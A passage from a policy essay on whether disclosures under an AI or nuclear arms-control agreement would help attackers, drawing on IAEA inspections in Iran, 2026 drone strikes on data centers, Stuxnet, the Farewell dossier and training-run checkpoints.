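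It seems unlikely that any of the killings required IAEA information. It is unclear whether the information helped with one of them, for example by confirming that a little-known manager was important. Iran could greatly strengthen its case by naming an inspector or releasing a message that outside experts could check.

### The scientists killed in June 2025

The attack Israel began on 13 June 2025 killed many more scientists than the earlier assassinations. Israel's military later listed 11 senior nuclear scientists it had killed on the opening night and afterwards. The Institute for Science and International Security added eight people from Iranian media reports, for a total of 19. Many of the scientists' relatives also died.

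It is misleading to call all 19 people targeted nuclear scientists. The eleven had all worked at or with the defense ministry organization that took over from the Amad Plan, and nine had been part of the plan itself. The institute could not connect any of the other eight to the organization or the plan. One was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list. Another was a prominent AI expert who may have died only because a neighboring building exploded.

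The opening-night attacks again required much more than names. Abbasi-Davani died in the building where Tehranchi lived, so Israel very likely knew at least one home address. Both names were already public. The United Nations put Abbasi-Davani on its sanctions list in 2007, and the United States sanctioned Tehranchi in 2019.

The institute argues that the earlier killings disrupted the program but were manageable, and that recovery may be far harder this time. The eleven people killed included experts in explosives, neutron sources and computer modeling, as well as managers who understood how the parts of a weapon fitted together. The program was very secretive, so only a few people may have known that. Israel also destroyed a copy of the nuclear archive and several facilities, and it threatened a much larger group of scientists through social media. Young physicists now have to consider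 that working on nuclear weapons could get their families killed.

Iranian officials disagreed in public. One said that "hundreds of nuclear scientists can replace those who were martyred". The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five scientists, said more candidly that their deaths had left a gap that would take time to fill, but that others could take their places.

The institute's evidence partly supports the Iranian side. Ten of the eleven had university posts, and Abbasi-Davani had spent years building courses that could supply recruits. Their average age was 60, which gave them decades to train successors. In the 2003 meetings, Tehranchi urged his colleagues to document everything they had done, and Ali Mohammadi wanted complete records so that the work would not be lost. The institute is probably right that the program lost a lot of practical experience, which is harder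 to replace than written knowledge. But the institute wants Iran's weapons work to fail, and it relied partly on files that Israel had seized and a list that Israel had published. Israel also bombed buildings and equipment at the same time, so the effect of the deaths is hard to separate from the effect of that damage.

Inspectors might have helped to answer the question, but the attacks cost them much of their access.

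### How the attacks changed inspections

On 2 July 2025, President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending Iran's cooperation with the IAEA. Iranian state television said the suspension would last until certain conditions were met, including "the guaranteed security of nuclear facilities and scientists" (Stockdale, 2025, *Iran orders suspension of cooperation with UN nuclear agency*).

An anonymous analyst in Tehran wrote for the Stimson Center, an American research institute, that the law banned new cameras, visits by inspectors and reports to the agency. The Supreme National Security Council, Iran's main security body, would decide when cooperation could resume. The conditions included physical safety and other countries' respect for what Iran sees as its right to enrich uranium. Inspectors left on 4 July. The analyst wrote that the attacks had strengthened a belief in Iran that complying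 with inspections invites attack instead of preventing it.

Eslami's letters show why that belief is attractive. He repeatedly pointed out that the bombed sites were under the agency's continuous monitoring. Monitoring did not prevent the attacks, though in earlier years it may have delayed them by giving other governments some confidence about what Iran was doing. The day before the first strikes, the agency's board censured Iran over old, unexplained traces of uranium.

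The damage to Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan created a new problem, because inspectors need information about the sites to account for the uranium, and an attacker could use the same information to decide whether to bomb them again. In December 2025 a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization said that handing over this information would not be appropriate, for technical and security reasons. Baghishov (2025) reports in *Iran holds back on sharing details on nuclear facilities* that Iran did not want others to know the extent of the damage.

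The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, during negotiations with Iran. Iran Daily's *Tehran rejects use of IAEA report as ‘tool of political pressure’* notes that they had bombed nuclear sites repeatedly in both conflicts. By August, Eslami was demanding agreement on a procedure for wartime inspections before anyone visited the damaged sites, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

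In early November 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program. Gulf News' *US announces $20 million reward for intel on Iran's nuclear programme* (2026) reported that the offer covered facilities, equipment and personnel, and included help with relocation. Deccan Chronicle's *US Offers $20 Million Reward for Info on Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2026) reported that Washington did not specify what would earn the full amount.

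Iran wrote to the IAEA about the reward, stressing the confidentiality of the agency's work and asking that nobody disclose, misuse or exploit information on Iran's program. This worry seems reasonable, because $20 million could tempt anyone with access to the files, including people who would never have spied out of conviction. The offer also suggests that Washington thought it still lacked information it wanted. That is weak evidence against the claim that the IAEA was giving it secrets, though the agency had little new to pass on after more than a year of restricted access.

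In a confidential report that month, the IAEA said Iran had told it that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American president to attack its nuclear facilities, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran also promised to resume full safeguards once conditions allowed. The agency called its lack of information a "proliferation concern" and encouraged Iran to consider gradual technical steps. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the report almost immediately, which gave Iran reason to doubt that the agency could keep information confidential.

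The agency had still not been able to visit the sites bombed in June 2025 or verify what had happened to Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium. Its inspectors did visit the Bushehr power plant on 12–15 September 2026, the only Iranian site they had inspected in months. It is hard to infer Iran's motives from that visit, because Iran might have allowed it whether it was cheating or feared for its scientists and sites. Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5%, so it is a poor place to hide weapons work, and inspectors there would learn little about the people and places Iran most wants to protect.

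The Stimson Center's analyst put the unverified stock at nearly 900 pounds of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for several weapons after further enrichment. Iran also has a history of restricting inspections to gain leverage in negotiations, so its complaints about security could be sincere, convenient or both. As in Iraq, the government could be refusing inspections because it is hiding weapons work or because it fears for its safety. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 have made the second explanation much more believable.

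Iran's uranium is no less dangerous than before. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the stockpile raises the level of openness needed to reassure Iran's rivals, while the threat of attack lowers the level that Iran can safely accept. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, argued in Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect. On 29 November, Eslami ruled out inspections of threatened or attacked sites for as long as the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes, according to Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026). A condemnation might satisfy Iran's sense of justice, but it would not prevent another attack or stop an attacker from obtaining an inspector's notes.

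## Are data-center locations secret enough for disclosure to matter?

Disclosing a data center's location helps an attacker only if the attacker doesn't already know it. In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centers, although no arms-control agreement had required anyone to declare the locations, so the attackers must have chosen their targets using other information. In the best-documented case, much of what the attacker needed to know was on the internet.

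### The strikes of 2026

In March, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that the strikes damaged the buildings, disrupted their power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused more damage. In September Amazon was still "unable to restore access to the resources and data" that customers had kept only at two of the sites, though most customers had recovered by using backups elsewhere. Iran's security chief warned in October that data centers would be targets if the fighting resumed.

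Russia began its own campaign against Ukrainian data centers in mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, interpreted it as a search for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after battlefield setbacks, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026). TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reported that the attacks disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households.

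The effects of the strikes depended heavily on whether a company had backups. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) describes two strikes on Kyiv office buildings a day apart. Datagroup kept all its services running from other sites, but Cosmonova had to shut down its data center, which interrupted several television channels. By 8 October, Russia had damaged or destroyed the data centers of at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* (2026).

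Ukraine then struck back with drones, hitting Yandex data centers in Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. Yandex is often called Russia's Google. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that these were three of the company's six data centers (Reuters counts only five large sites) and that two of the three stopped working altogether. Russians lost access to email, payments and taxis, and some said they couldn't buy food because their money was in a Yandex account. The failures spread as far as Kazakhstan and Serbia.

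On 14 October Ukrainian drones also hit a data center belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main rival in AI. Sberbank said its services were running normally. Russian state media had announced in 2024 that the site would host the country's biggest supercomputer, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* (2026), a Reuters story published by KSL.

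None of these attacks was clearly preventive sabotage. Ukraine described its strikes as a response to Russia's, although Reuters said they appeared to target Moscow's ambitions in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Ukraine's strikes to have little effect on the global AI race because Russia is so far behind the United States and China. But the attacks show how much an attacker can achieve without a declaration from the other side.

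### What Yandex had already published

Yandex trains its language model, YandexGPT, on three supercomputers. According to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026), Yandex announced in 2021, when the most powerful one ranked 19th in the world, that two of the three were in Sasovo. The third was in Vladimir. On a public page called *Supercomputers*, Yandex also said that it used all three specifically for machine learning, and gave the number and type of chips in the largest.

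Others have published more. Data Center Map, a public directory, lists street addresses for four Yandex data centers. In July 2025, JINR, a Russian research institute, published an account of its engineers' visit to the Vladimir site. *MLIT specialists became familiar with experience of colleagues from Yandex* (2025) also names the towns of four other Yandex data centers.

The data center in Sasovo shows why such details can matter. It occupies part of a former machine-tool factory, so an analyst who hadn't read the 2021 announcement might well have mistaken it for an ordinary factory in satellite pictures.

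By the time of the attacks, Yandex was trying to hide some of this. On 8 October the Russian outlet Verstka found that Yandex's map service had blurred the satellite images of the four data centers that run Yandex's cloud service. According to *"Яндекс" приховав на картах дата-центри у чотирьох областях РФ* (2026), by the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, searching for their addresses did not bring up the data centers either. Nobody has established when the blurring began. One of the four, Sasovo, was already on fire, and within three days Ukraine had hit two of the other three.

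The blurring probably achieved little, since an attacker could use a different map. It may even have backfired slightly. Yandex's maps had previously shown a fake forest over a Russian missile position, so an observer could take a doctored patch as a sign that something important was underneath.

No public account shows whether Ukraine used the published information to guide the drones. Ukraine's own intelligence services could have found the sites through informants or satellite pictures.

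The choice of targets is weak evidence that Ukraine was aiming at the supercomputers. The three sites it hit included both of those with supercomputers, which would happen 20% of the time if it had picked three of Yandex's six data centers at random. But all three sites also supported the cloud service, so Ukraine could have been aiming at that instead. Three random picks from the four cloud sites would include both supercomputer sites half the time. Kaluga, the third target, had no supercomputer but was Yandex's largest data center, so size may have mattered too.

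Yandex has since become more careful. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reported that the company said on 26 October it had moved all three supercomputers to more secure locations, which it did not name. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) reported that a source close to the company told Forbes Russia the machines work independently and can therefore be in different places.

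### Did the strikes destroy the supercomputers?

Accounts of the damage conflict. On the day of the first strike, Yandex would not say whether the supercomputers had survived. It also did not rule out having lost equipment in Sasovo (Черкесова, *«Яндекс» не исключил потерю оборудования дата-центра в Сасово*, 2026).

A week later the science outlet T-invariant published interviews with four computing specialists, who were convinced Yandex's computing capacity had been seriously damaged. Their main argument was that soot can ruin electronics that the flames never reach. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), which reprints the article, estimates that cleaning could take months and replacing the chips could take years. But in its statement of 26 October, Yandex said all three machines were unharmed.

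Neither side is fully convincing. The specialists were reasoning from the damage smoke usually does, apparently without having seen the machines. Yandex had good reasons to play down the damage, because its shares had fallen by more than 3% after the first strike and admitting a loss would have confirmed to Ukraine that the attack had worked. On both accounts, the supercomputers were out of service for a while, since Yandex itself said they would resume their work "once brought back online". An independent test of their performance would settle the question, but Yandex has little reason to allow one during the war.

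Damage reports also help attackers choose targets, as in the case of Iran's bombed nuclear sites. But Yandex could not hide the fire at its Sasovo site, because a free NASA map of fires around the world showed it shortly after 2 a.m. on the night of the attack. Anyone could see from the map that the building was burning, but not whether the chips inside still worked.

### What can outsiders see?

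Large data centers are hard to hide. They take up a lot of land, most are above ground, and they need power lines and cooling equipment. Satellites can photograph them during construction, much as Cold War satellites photographed missile silos.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests how much an analyst can learn from satellite pictures, mostly free or commercial ones. One of its two cases is a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the developer announced that the steel structures were complete. A picture from earlier that month showed that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel frame seems to have neared completion only around August. The developer might have meant something else by "steel structures", but the pictures gave outsiders a better idea of the project's progress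 than press releases did.

The other case is Colossus, a data center in Memphis where the American company xAI has about 200,000 AI chips. The analyst could pick out the main hall, the equipment that takes power from the grid, the generators and the cooling units. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest American AI data centers, estimates a site's electricity use from its cooling equipment. Its estimate for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. This is too rough to catch a small violation of an agreement, but easily good enough to tell a very large site from a medium one.

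Other public records can narrow the range. A local utility had published the capacity of some of the Memphis site's electrical equipment, which let the analyst estimate the capacity of a newer part that looked similar. The utility later confirmed the estimate was about right. Permits can also be compared with photographs. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the site, while the permits xAI had been offered covered 15.

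| Source | What it can reveal | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Size, stage of construction, visible power and cooling equipment | The number and type of chips, and what they are computing |
| Building and pollution permits | What the developer plans to install | Whether the developer sticks to the plan |
| Utility records | How much electricity a new customer wants | Often the customer's name, and the purpose |
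| Company announcements | The owner, the purpose and sometimes the chips | Delays and anything embarrassing |

These methods work best when the analyst already knows where to look. The federation warns that finding even very large data centers from scratch may not be feasible, because their buildings can look like generic industrial ones. As a first clue, a building with trucks and loading areas but no power or cooling equipment is usually a warehouse. Smaller data centers may occupy existing buildings and show no distinctive features. In May 2024, the Ajman site was just two construction yards, and no one had officially announced what would be built there.

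Ordinary satellite pictures are also poor at showing what happens after a site opens. Cars in the parking lot show that staff have come to work, but not whether the center is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A heat-sensing satellite launched in March 2026 can distinguish details about 3.5 meters across, which might show how heavily a site is being used. But a chip gives off heat whatever it is computing, so even a perfect heat map would not reveal the purpose of the work.

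The public also knows less about data-center locations in some countries than in others. The federation describes China and the United Arab Emirates as less transparent, and recommends satellite monitoring especially there. If American companies advertise their sites and Chinese companies say less, Washington would probably learn more than Beijing from an equal exchange of addresses. Soviet officials faced much the same imbalance in 1955.

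### What are company secrecy agreements protecting?

American data centers are well documented, even though the companies that build them try hard to keep them secret. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes an NBC News review of more than 30 data-center proposals in 14 states. In most of them, local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid them to discuss the project. Most proposals also involved what looked like shell companies, which hide the real developer's name. A separate study found NDAs in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers.

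The industry's main explanation is that companies don't want rivals to learn their plans before they announce them. The AI Now Institute's *Transparency*, a guide by an American research group critical of the industry, adds that developers also worry about their negotiations over tax breaks. Neither concern has much to do with drones, and the agreements reflect that. They keep a project quiet while the developer buys land and seeks approval, and some last for years afterward, but they can't hide an enormous building once it is standing.

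Attempts to keep a data center secret sometimes fail even before construction. In Mason County, Kentucky, residents could not find out who wanted to buy their farms, and officials rejected their requests for records. Yet documents from a local power cooperative showed that a new customer was asking for upgrades to support a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031, about seven times the published capacity of Colossus. The documents did not name the customer, but a foreign intelligence service would learn from them that someone planned a data center of that size in the area.

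People who live near data centers have more ordinary reasons for wanting information. They worry about electricity bills, water, noise and air pollution, and they want to know whom to hold responsible. Five elected officials told NBC News that nondisclosure agreements barred them from informing their constituents. In Tucson, Arizona, residents who had been given few facts about a project worked out that it would use more electricity than all the city's homes combined. The city council then rejected the project.

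The AI Now Institute wants governments to ban these agreements and make data centers publish their electricity and water use every month, along with the names of the companies involved. Some places have adopted weaker rules. Pima County, which surrounds Tucson, now requires the agreements to expire 90 days before officials vote on a project.

Most of the list seems unlikely to help a saboteur much. An attacker would learn little from noise studies and water figures about which site matters most to a country's AI program, and could already estimate electricity use from pictures. Company names are more sensitive. If the public learns that a leading AI developer is the only customer of a very large data center, an attacker can make a good guess about what happens there. In some of its proposals, the institute suggests disclosing which companies use a center, though its main concern is harmful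 uses of AI, not sabotage.

A reasonable compromise might be to publish the developer's name and the project's effects on the neighborhood, but not how the customer divides its work among sites. Residents would still learn nearly everything they need to object to a project. Keeping the whole project secret would deprive them of much more information and would do little to protect the site once it was built.

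### What does a disclosure add?

The marginal value of a disclosure is what it adds to what an attacker already knows or could easily find out. A fact that sounds harmless can add much more than one that sounds very sensitive, which may add almost nothing.

Suppose a rival can see all 30 of a country's large data centers but doesn't know that only 3 of them train new AI models. The rival has enough weapons to strike 3 sites, and every strike succeeds. If it chooses at random, each strike has a 3-in-30 chance of hitting a training site, so it hits 0.3 training sites on average. It has a 72% chance of missing all 3 training sites.

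Now suppose the country gives the rival a list of the 30 addresses. The rival learns nothing new, so the expected number of training sites hit is still 0.3. But if the country declares what each site does, the rival can hit all 3 training sites, which is ten times the expected damage.

The calculation changes if the rival has found only 29 of the 30 sites and the one it missed is a training site.

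| What the rival knows | Training sites hit on average by 3 strikes |
|---|---|
| 29 sites, but not what they do | 0.21 |
| 30 sites, but not what they do | 0.30 |
| 29 sites and what they do | 2 |
| 30 sites and what they do | 3 |

The hidden site's address is worth 0.09 of a training site to a rival that doesn't know what the sites do, but a whole training site to one that does. So to judge the danger of one disclosure, negotiators need to consider what else the rival knows, including what it learned from last year's disclosures.

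This example exaggerates the rival's ignorance. Real intelligence services would look at company announcements, electricity use and the size of each site. If they could narrow the 30 sites down to 6 that included all 3 training sites, three random strikes among those 6 would hit 1.5 training sites on average, and declaring each site's function would add only another 1.5. Declaring that Yandex's Sasovo site held AI supercomputers would have given a rival almost no new information, because the company had said so publicly five years earlier.

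The number of available weapons also matters. A rival with enough cheap drones to strike all 30 sites doesn't need to know which ones do the training. A declaration would still let it skip the other 27 and avoid the anger that would follow from cutting millions of people off from their email and bank accounts.

What a building is used for can therefore be more sensitive than where it is, but it can also change more quickly. Some buildings also have more than one use. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that two of the Yandex sites provided ordinary cloud services as well as supporting AI. If a company can move its training to another building, an old declaration may send an attacker to the wrong place. Yandex says it moved its supercomputers within about two weeks of the last strike. Training at the largest American sites may be harder to move, however. Yandex's biggest supercomputer had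 1,592 AI chips. Colossus has more than a hundred times as many, and few other buildings could supply the power and cooling for that many chips.

A government worried about a secret race for superintelligence most wants to know which sites are training the most capable models. Being told about buildings it can already see would do little to reassure it. The disclosures that would make an AI agreement most reassuring are therefore likely to be the ones that give an attacker the most additional help.

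### Will data centers become harder to find?

The strikes are already giving governments and companies reasons to hide more. In October Russia's digital ministry sent data-center operators guidance on protecting their sites from drones. The full document is not public, but the newspaper Kommersant examined it and reported that the ministry prefers underground, rock-sheltered or bunker locations for the most important facilities and recommends making existing ones harder to spot from the air. Industry sources told Kommersant that protection could raise the price of data-center services by about 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Circulates Data Center Defense Guidance After Drone Strikes* (2026).

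Companies can also spread their equipment out. After Ukrainian drones hit the large warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries, the company decided to divide its stock among smaller ones, and Meduza suggested that Yandex might do something similar with its servers. That would be relatively easy for search and email but harder for training the largest models, which works best when huge numbers of chips sit close together.

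If more countries follow Russia's advice, satellite pictures will reveal less, and lists of addresses will become more valuable to attackers. Rivals will also have more trouble telling whether a government is hiding its data centers out of fear or to deceive them, as they did in Iraq. A state that puts its chips in a bunker to protect them from drones would have to reveal the bunker to prove its innocence.

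## Would naming suppliers, staff or training schedules be more dangerous?

Satellites can photograph a large data center, but they cannot show who supplied its equipment, who has access to the most advanced models or when the next training run begins. Disclosing any of these might therefore help an attacker more than disclosing an address. There are useful precedents for suppliers, staff and schedules, but no attacker in them is known to have gotten its information from an arms-control agreement.

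### The Soviet shopping list

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, secretly collected Western technology that Moscow could not make or legally buy. Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated this technology, photographed about 4,000 KGB documents for French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. France shared the documents with the United States in 1981.

Weiss's *The Farewell Dossier* reports that the Farewell documents named more than 200 KGB officers and showed which technology the KGB still wanted. Weiss, who worked on President Ronald Reagan's National Security Council staff, proposed in January 1982 that the CIA supply some of that technology, altered to look genuine but fail later. He writes that doctored computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor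 factory.

Weiss thought the plan would work even if the KGB found out, because Soviet officials would then distrust everything they had stolen. A leaked supplier list could do similar damage today, because an owner who knew that a rival had the list might have to recheck years of deliveries, even if the rival had tampered with none of them.

The most famous part of the story, an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982, is also the most doubtful. Thomas Reed, a former air force secretary, wrote in a 2004 memoir that sabotaged software had caused it. The National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) retells the story but notes that the archive, which collects declassified American documents, had found no government records of the explosion. In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, the man who ran the KGB's office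 in the region calls the account "rubbish". He remembered only a pipeline fire that April. Investigators blamed it on bad construction, and workers repaired the damage in a day.

The archive puts the explosion around Halloween, while The Moscow Times says the memoir put it in the summer. Schneier (2020), in *Story of Gus Weiss*, wonders whether there was a massive explosion. A KGB officer had a reason to deny a defeat, but Weiss had good reason to boast of a success, and he mentions the turbines but not an explosion. The CIA probably did pass on doctored technology, but the explosion may never have happened.

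The case is an imperfect guide to AI because the KGB was buying in secret. A company that buys equipment openly is harder to fool because, unlike a secret buyer, it can ask the manufacturer whether a part is genuine and send it back if it isn't. The closest modern parallel is a country that gets restricted AI chips through smugglers, and such a country would have good reason to keep its suppliers' names out of any declaration.

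### How Stuxnet reached Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It came to light in 2010, and most researchers believe the United States and Israel created it. The plant's control system had no connection to the internet, so the attackers needed someone or something to carry the software inside.

Contractors seem to have been one route by which Stuxnet reached its target. Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through. In *Stuxnet* (2014), the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky uses the records in more than 2,000 copies to trace the 2009 and 2010 versions back to five Iranian organizations. Four worked on industrial control systems, and Kaspersky thinks the fifth was probably the main developer of Iran's centrifuges.

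The attackers could have found several of these companies without a spy. Some described their work on their own websites, one was on an American sanctions list, and a newspaper in Dubai had linked another to a smuggling case in 2006. An official list of contractors would still have saved the attackers some searching and confirmed which companies mattered.

Using suppliers also made the attack hard to contain. Kaspersky believes one infection spread from a contractor to a large steel company and from there to thousands of other systems. Stuxnet eventually infected hundreds of thousands of computers, including some in Russia and Belarus. A government that attacks through a shared supplier may harm countries it has no dispute with.

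The attackers needed to know much more than who the contractors were. Ralph Langner, a German expert on industrial control systems, judged that Stuxnet required "an extreme amount of intelligence about the Natanz plant layout". He also thought the attackers had probably tested it on a model of the plant.

### Matching the evidence afterwards

After the attack, analysts found striking matches between Stuxnet and public information about Natanz.

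The first match came from IAEA reports, which Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* to show that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. Natanz arranged its centrifuges in groups of 164. Langner's *417 data structures cascade structure reported damage* (2010) points out that part of the code was organized as six groups of 164, a total of 984, which is very close to the number replaced.

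Another match came from a publicity photograph. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad toured Natanz in 2008, and his office published pictures that showed the control screens. iTnews' *Stuxnet a 'perfect match' to Iran nuclear facility, photo reveals* reports that Langner compared the dots on one screen with Stuxnet's code and found the same arrangement of centrifuges. Iran had tried to keep that arrangement secret, and apparently nobody in the press office realized what the screens showed.

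Neither match shows that the attackers took what they needed from the inspectors and the photograph. The IAEA reports of broken centrifuges describe the result of the attack, so they came too late to help plan it. Albright and his coauthors add that the agency didn't know exactly which control equipment the plant used. If Natanz was the target, the attackers knew more about that equipment than the inspectors did.

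The photograph has a similar problem, because it came too late to help the attackers with the first version of Stuxnet. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* describes a version that was in operation by 2007, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet computer virus much older than once thought* reports that development had begun as early as 2005. The photograph might still have helped the attackers check their later work.

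The attackers also seem to have had a source that explains their knowledge better than a photograph does. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, report that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic and supplied crucial data. Their account relies on intelligence sources, so outsiders can't fully check it.

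Analysts who already have the code know what to look for in a picture. Someone designing the code would have had to guess which of thousands of published details were important and correct, so a match between the code and a picture found after an attack is weak evidence of how the attacker planned it.

Stuxnet also did less damage than its reputation suggests. Albright and his coauthors could not rule out that some of the centrifuges broke because they were badly made, and Iran's production of enriched uranium rose during the same months. Their institute later concluded, in a report quoted in the newspaper Dawn, that Stuxnet had delayed the expansion of Natanz but not stopped it.

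### How much do AI data centers depend on their suppliers?

American AI data centers depend heavily on imported parts, and many of those parts come from the country Washington worries about most.

Harris and Harris (2025) warn in *America's Superintelligence Project* that China makes key data-center components and could compromise them for surveillance or sabotage. They run Gladstone AI, a company that advises the American government, and they interviewed more than 100 specialists. They write that moving production to the United States would take years. Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, which adds another dependency.

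A supplier can also cause harm without sabotage, by delaying parts. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, notes that some parts already have waiting lists of several years. Harris and Harris expect China to delay replacement parts if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence. These delays could look like ordinary shortages, so US officials might not know whether they were an attack.

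Their most alarming estimate is that an attack costing $20,000 could put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months to a year. They sensibly blacked out the details before publication, but this means readers can't judge the estimate. Much of their other evidence comes from unnamed people, so it is better treated as a warning than as a measurement.

Other researchers agree that this dependence exists. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the think tank New America, says that outside suppliers develop most data-center components and that Chinese companies are the only makers of many of those used for AI. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, draws on 21 experts and calls the dependence a chokepoint that adversaries can exploit. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) expects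 China's role in assembling "physical AI", such as robots and smart devices, to create new dependencies. But it notes that China needs foreign customers, so cutting them off would hurt Chinese companies too.

IAPS wants governments to map these dependencies thoroughly and then move production to safer places. The map would be needed to fix the problem, but it would also be close to what a saboteur would want. Lee raises a similar issue with software. American officials encourage developers to publish an "ingredients list" of the code in their products so that customers can check for known flaws, but attackers can read the list as well. Publishing is usually worth the risk for software, since a developer can often fix a flaw within days, but the case for it is weaker for equipment that takes two years to replace.

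The danger depends heavily on the level of detail. American data centers are already publicly known to use many Chinese parts, so saying so in a treaty declaration would add nothing. Beijing can also ask Chinese manufacturers what they have sold, though it may not know which building the parts went to if they passed through several distributors. It would learn much more from a list of a particular site's non-Chinese suppliers, delivery dates and parts without spares.

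Inspectors don't need that much detail to check a limit on AI chips. But tracking other specialized parts to find hidden sites, as some have proposed, would produce the more dangerous kind of list.

### What would a staff list add?

Unlike Iran's small, secret weapons team, the leading AI developers employ thousands of people, and many of their researchers publish under their own names. Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models credits more than 3,000 people. A foreign intelligence service could start with that list and then search conference programs and professional networking sites.

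A large workforce also limits the damage from an attack on staff. Losing 5 people would remove a quarter of a team of 20, but less than 0.2% of a workforce of 3,000. These percentages may understate the damage, because a few people may understand something that nobody else does. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) includes skilled workers among the resources that a rival could try to degrade, along with chips, power, water and data. In its model, a country can train new workers only with a delay and at high cost. The model has no numbers yet, so it doesn't show how long the delay would be.

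An official staff list would still tell a saboteur more than published author lists do. Author lists go out of date when people change jobs, and they reveal little about who has access to what. They may also omit the engineers who keep the computers running and the staff who control access to unreleased models, who might matter more to a saboteur than a famous scientist.

Publishing personal details about staff would be more dangerous. Harris and Harris claim that China's government pressures people, including American citizens, who have relatives or money in China, and that a large share of the researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals. If a staff list included nationality and family ties, a foreign intelligence service could use it to choose whom to pressure. The employees' own government could also misuse it by treating people as suspects because of where they were born.

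Harris and Harris believe that China has almost certainly infiltrated all the leading American AI companies. If so, it can already get staff names, and a disclosure would mostly help countries with weaker intelligence services. China also seems able to find the people it wants by ordinary means. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (Antonio-Vila, 2025) discusses a report on growing Chinese government efforts to recruit AI scientists based in the United States.

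The best-known recent threats to AI staff have come from individuals. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after a threat from a man who had been involved in anti-AI activism. In April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at the home of the company's chief executive. Federal prosecutors said he was carrying a document that appeared to list the names and addresses of other AI executives and investors. People like this have no intelligence service, so a published staff list could help them more than it would help a rival state.

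Governments already treat some AI researchers as national assets. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travelers might reveal secrets or that Washington might detain them as bargaining chips. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while officials reviewed its sale to Meta. That restriction concerned the sale rather than a fear of assassination, but a government that restricts its experts' travel is unlikely to give a rival a list of their names.

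### What can an attacker do with a training date?

During a training run, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which training can resume. An attack near the end of the run therefore wouldn't destroy all the work done so far. If a developer saves a checkpoint every hour, an interruption at a random moment destroys half an hour of work on average.

AI developers need checkpoints even in peacetime because hardware fails so often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training one of its Llama 3 models, or almost eight a day. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time doing useful work.

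Checkpoints help much less if the attack destroys the data center. Suppose a training run takes 90 days and the developer has no other site where it could continue the run. The table shows how many days late the model would be (the numbers are invented).

| When the attack happens | 2-day outage, recent checkpoint | 2-day outage, no checkpoint | 180-day outage, recent checkpoint | 180-day outage, no checkpoint |
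|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days before the run | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Day 10 | 2 | 12 | 180 | 190 |
| Day 80 | 2 | 82 | 180 | 260 |

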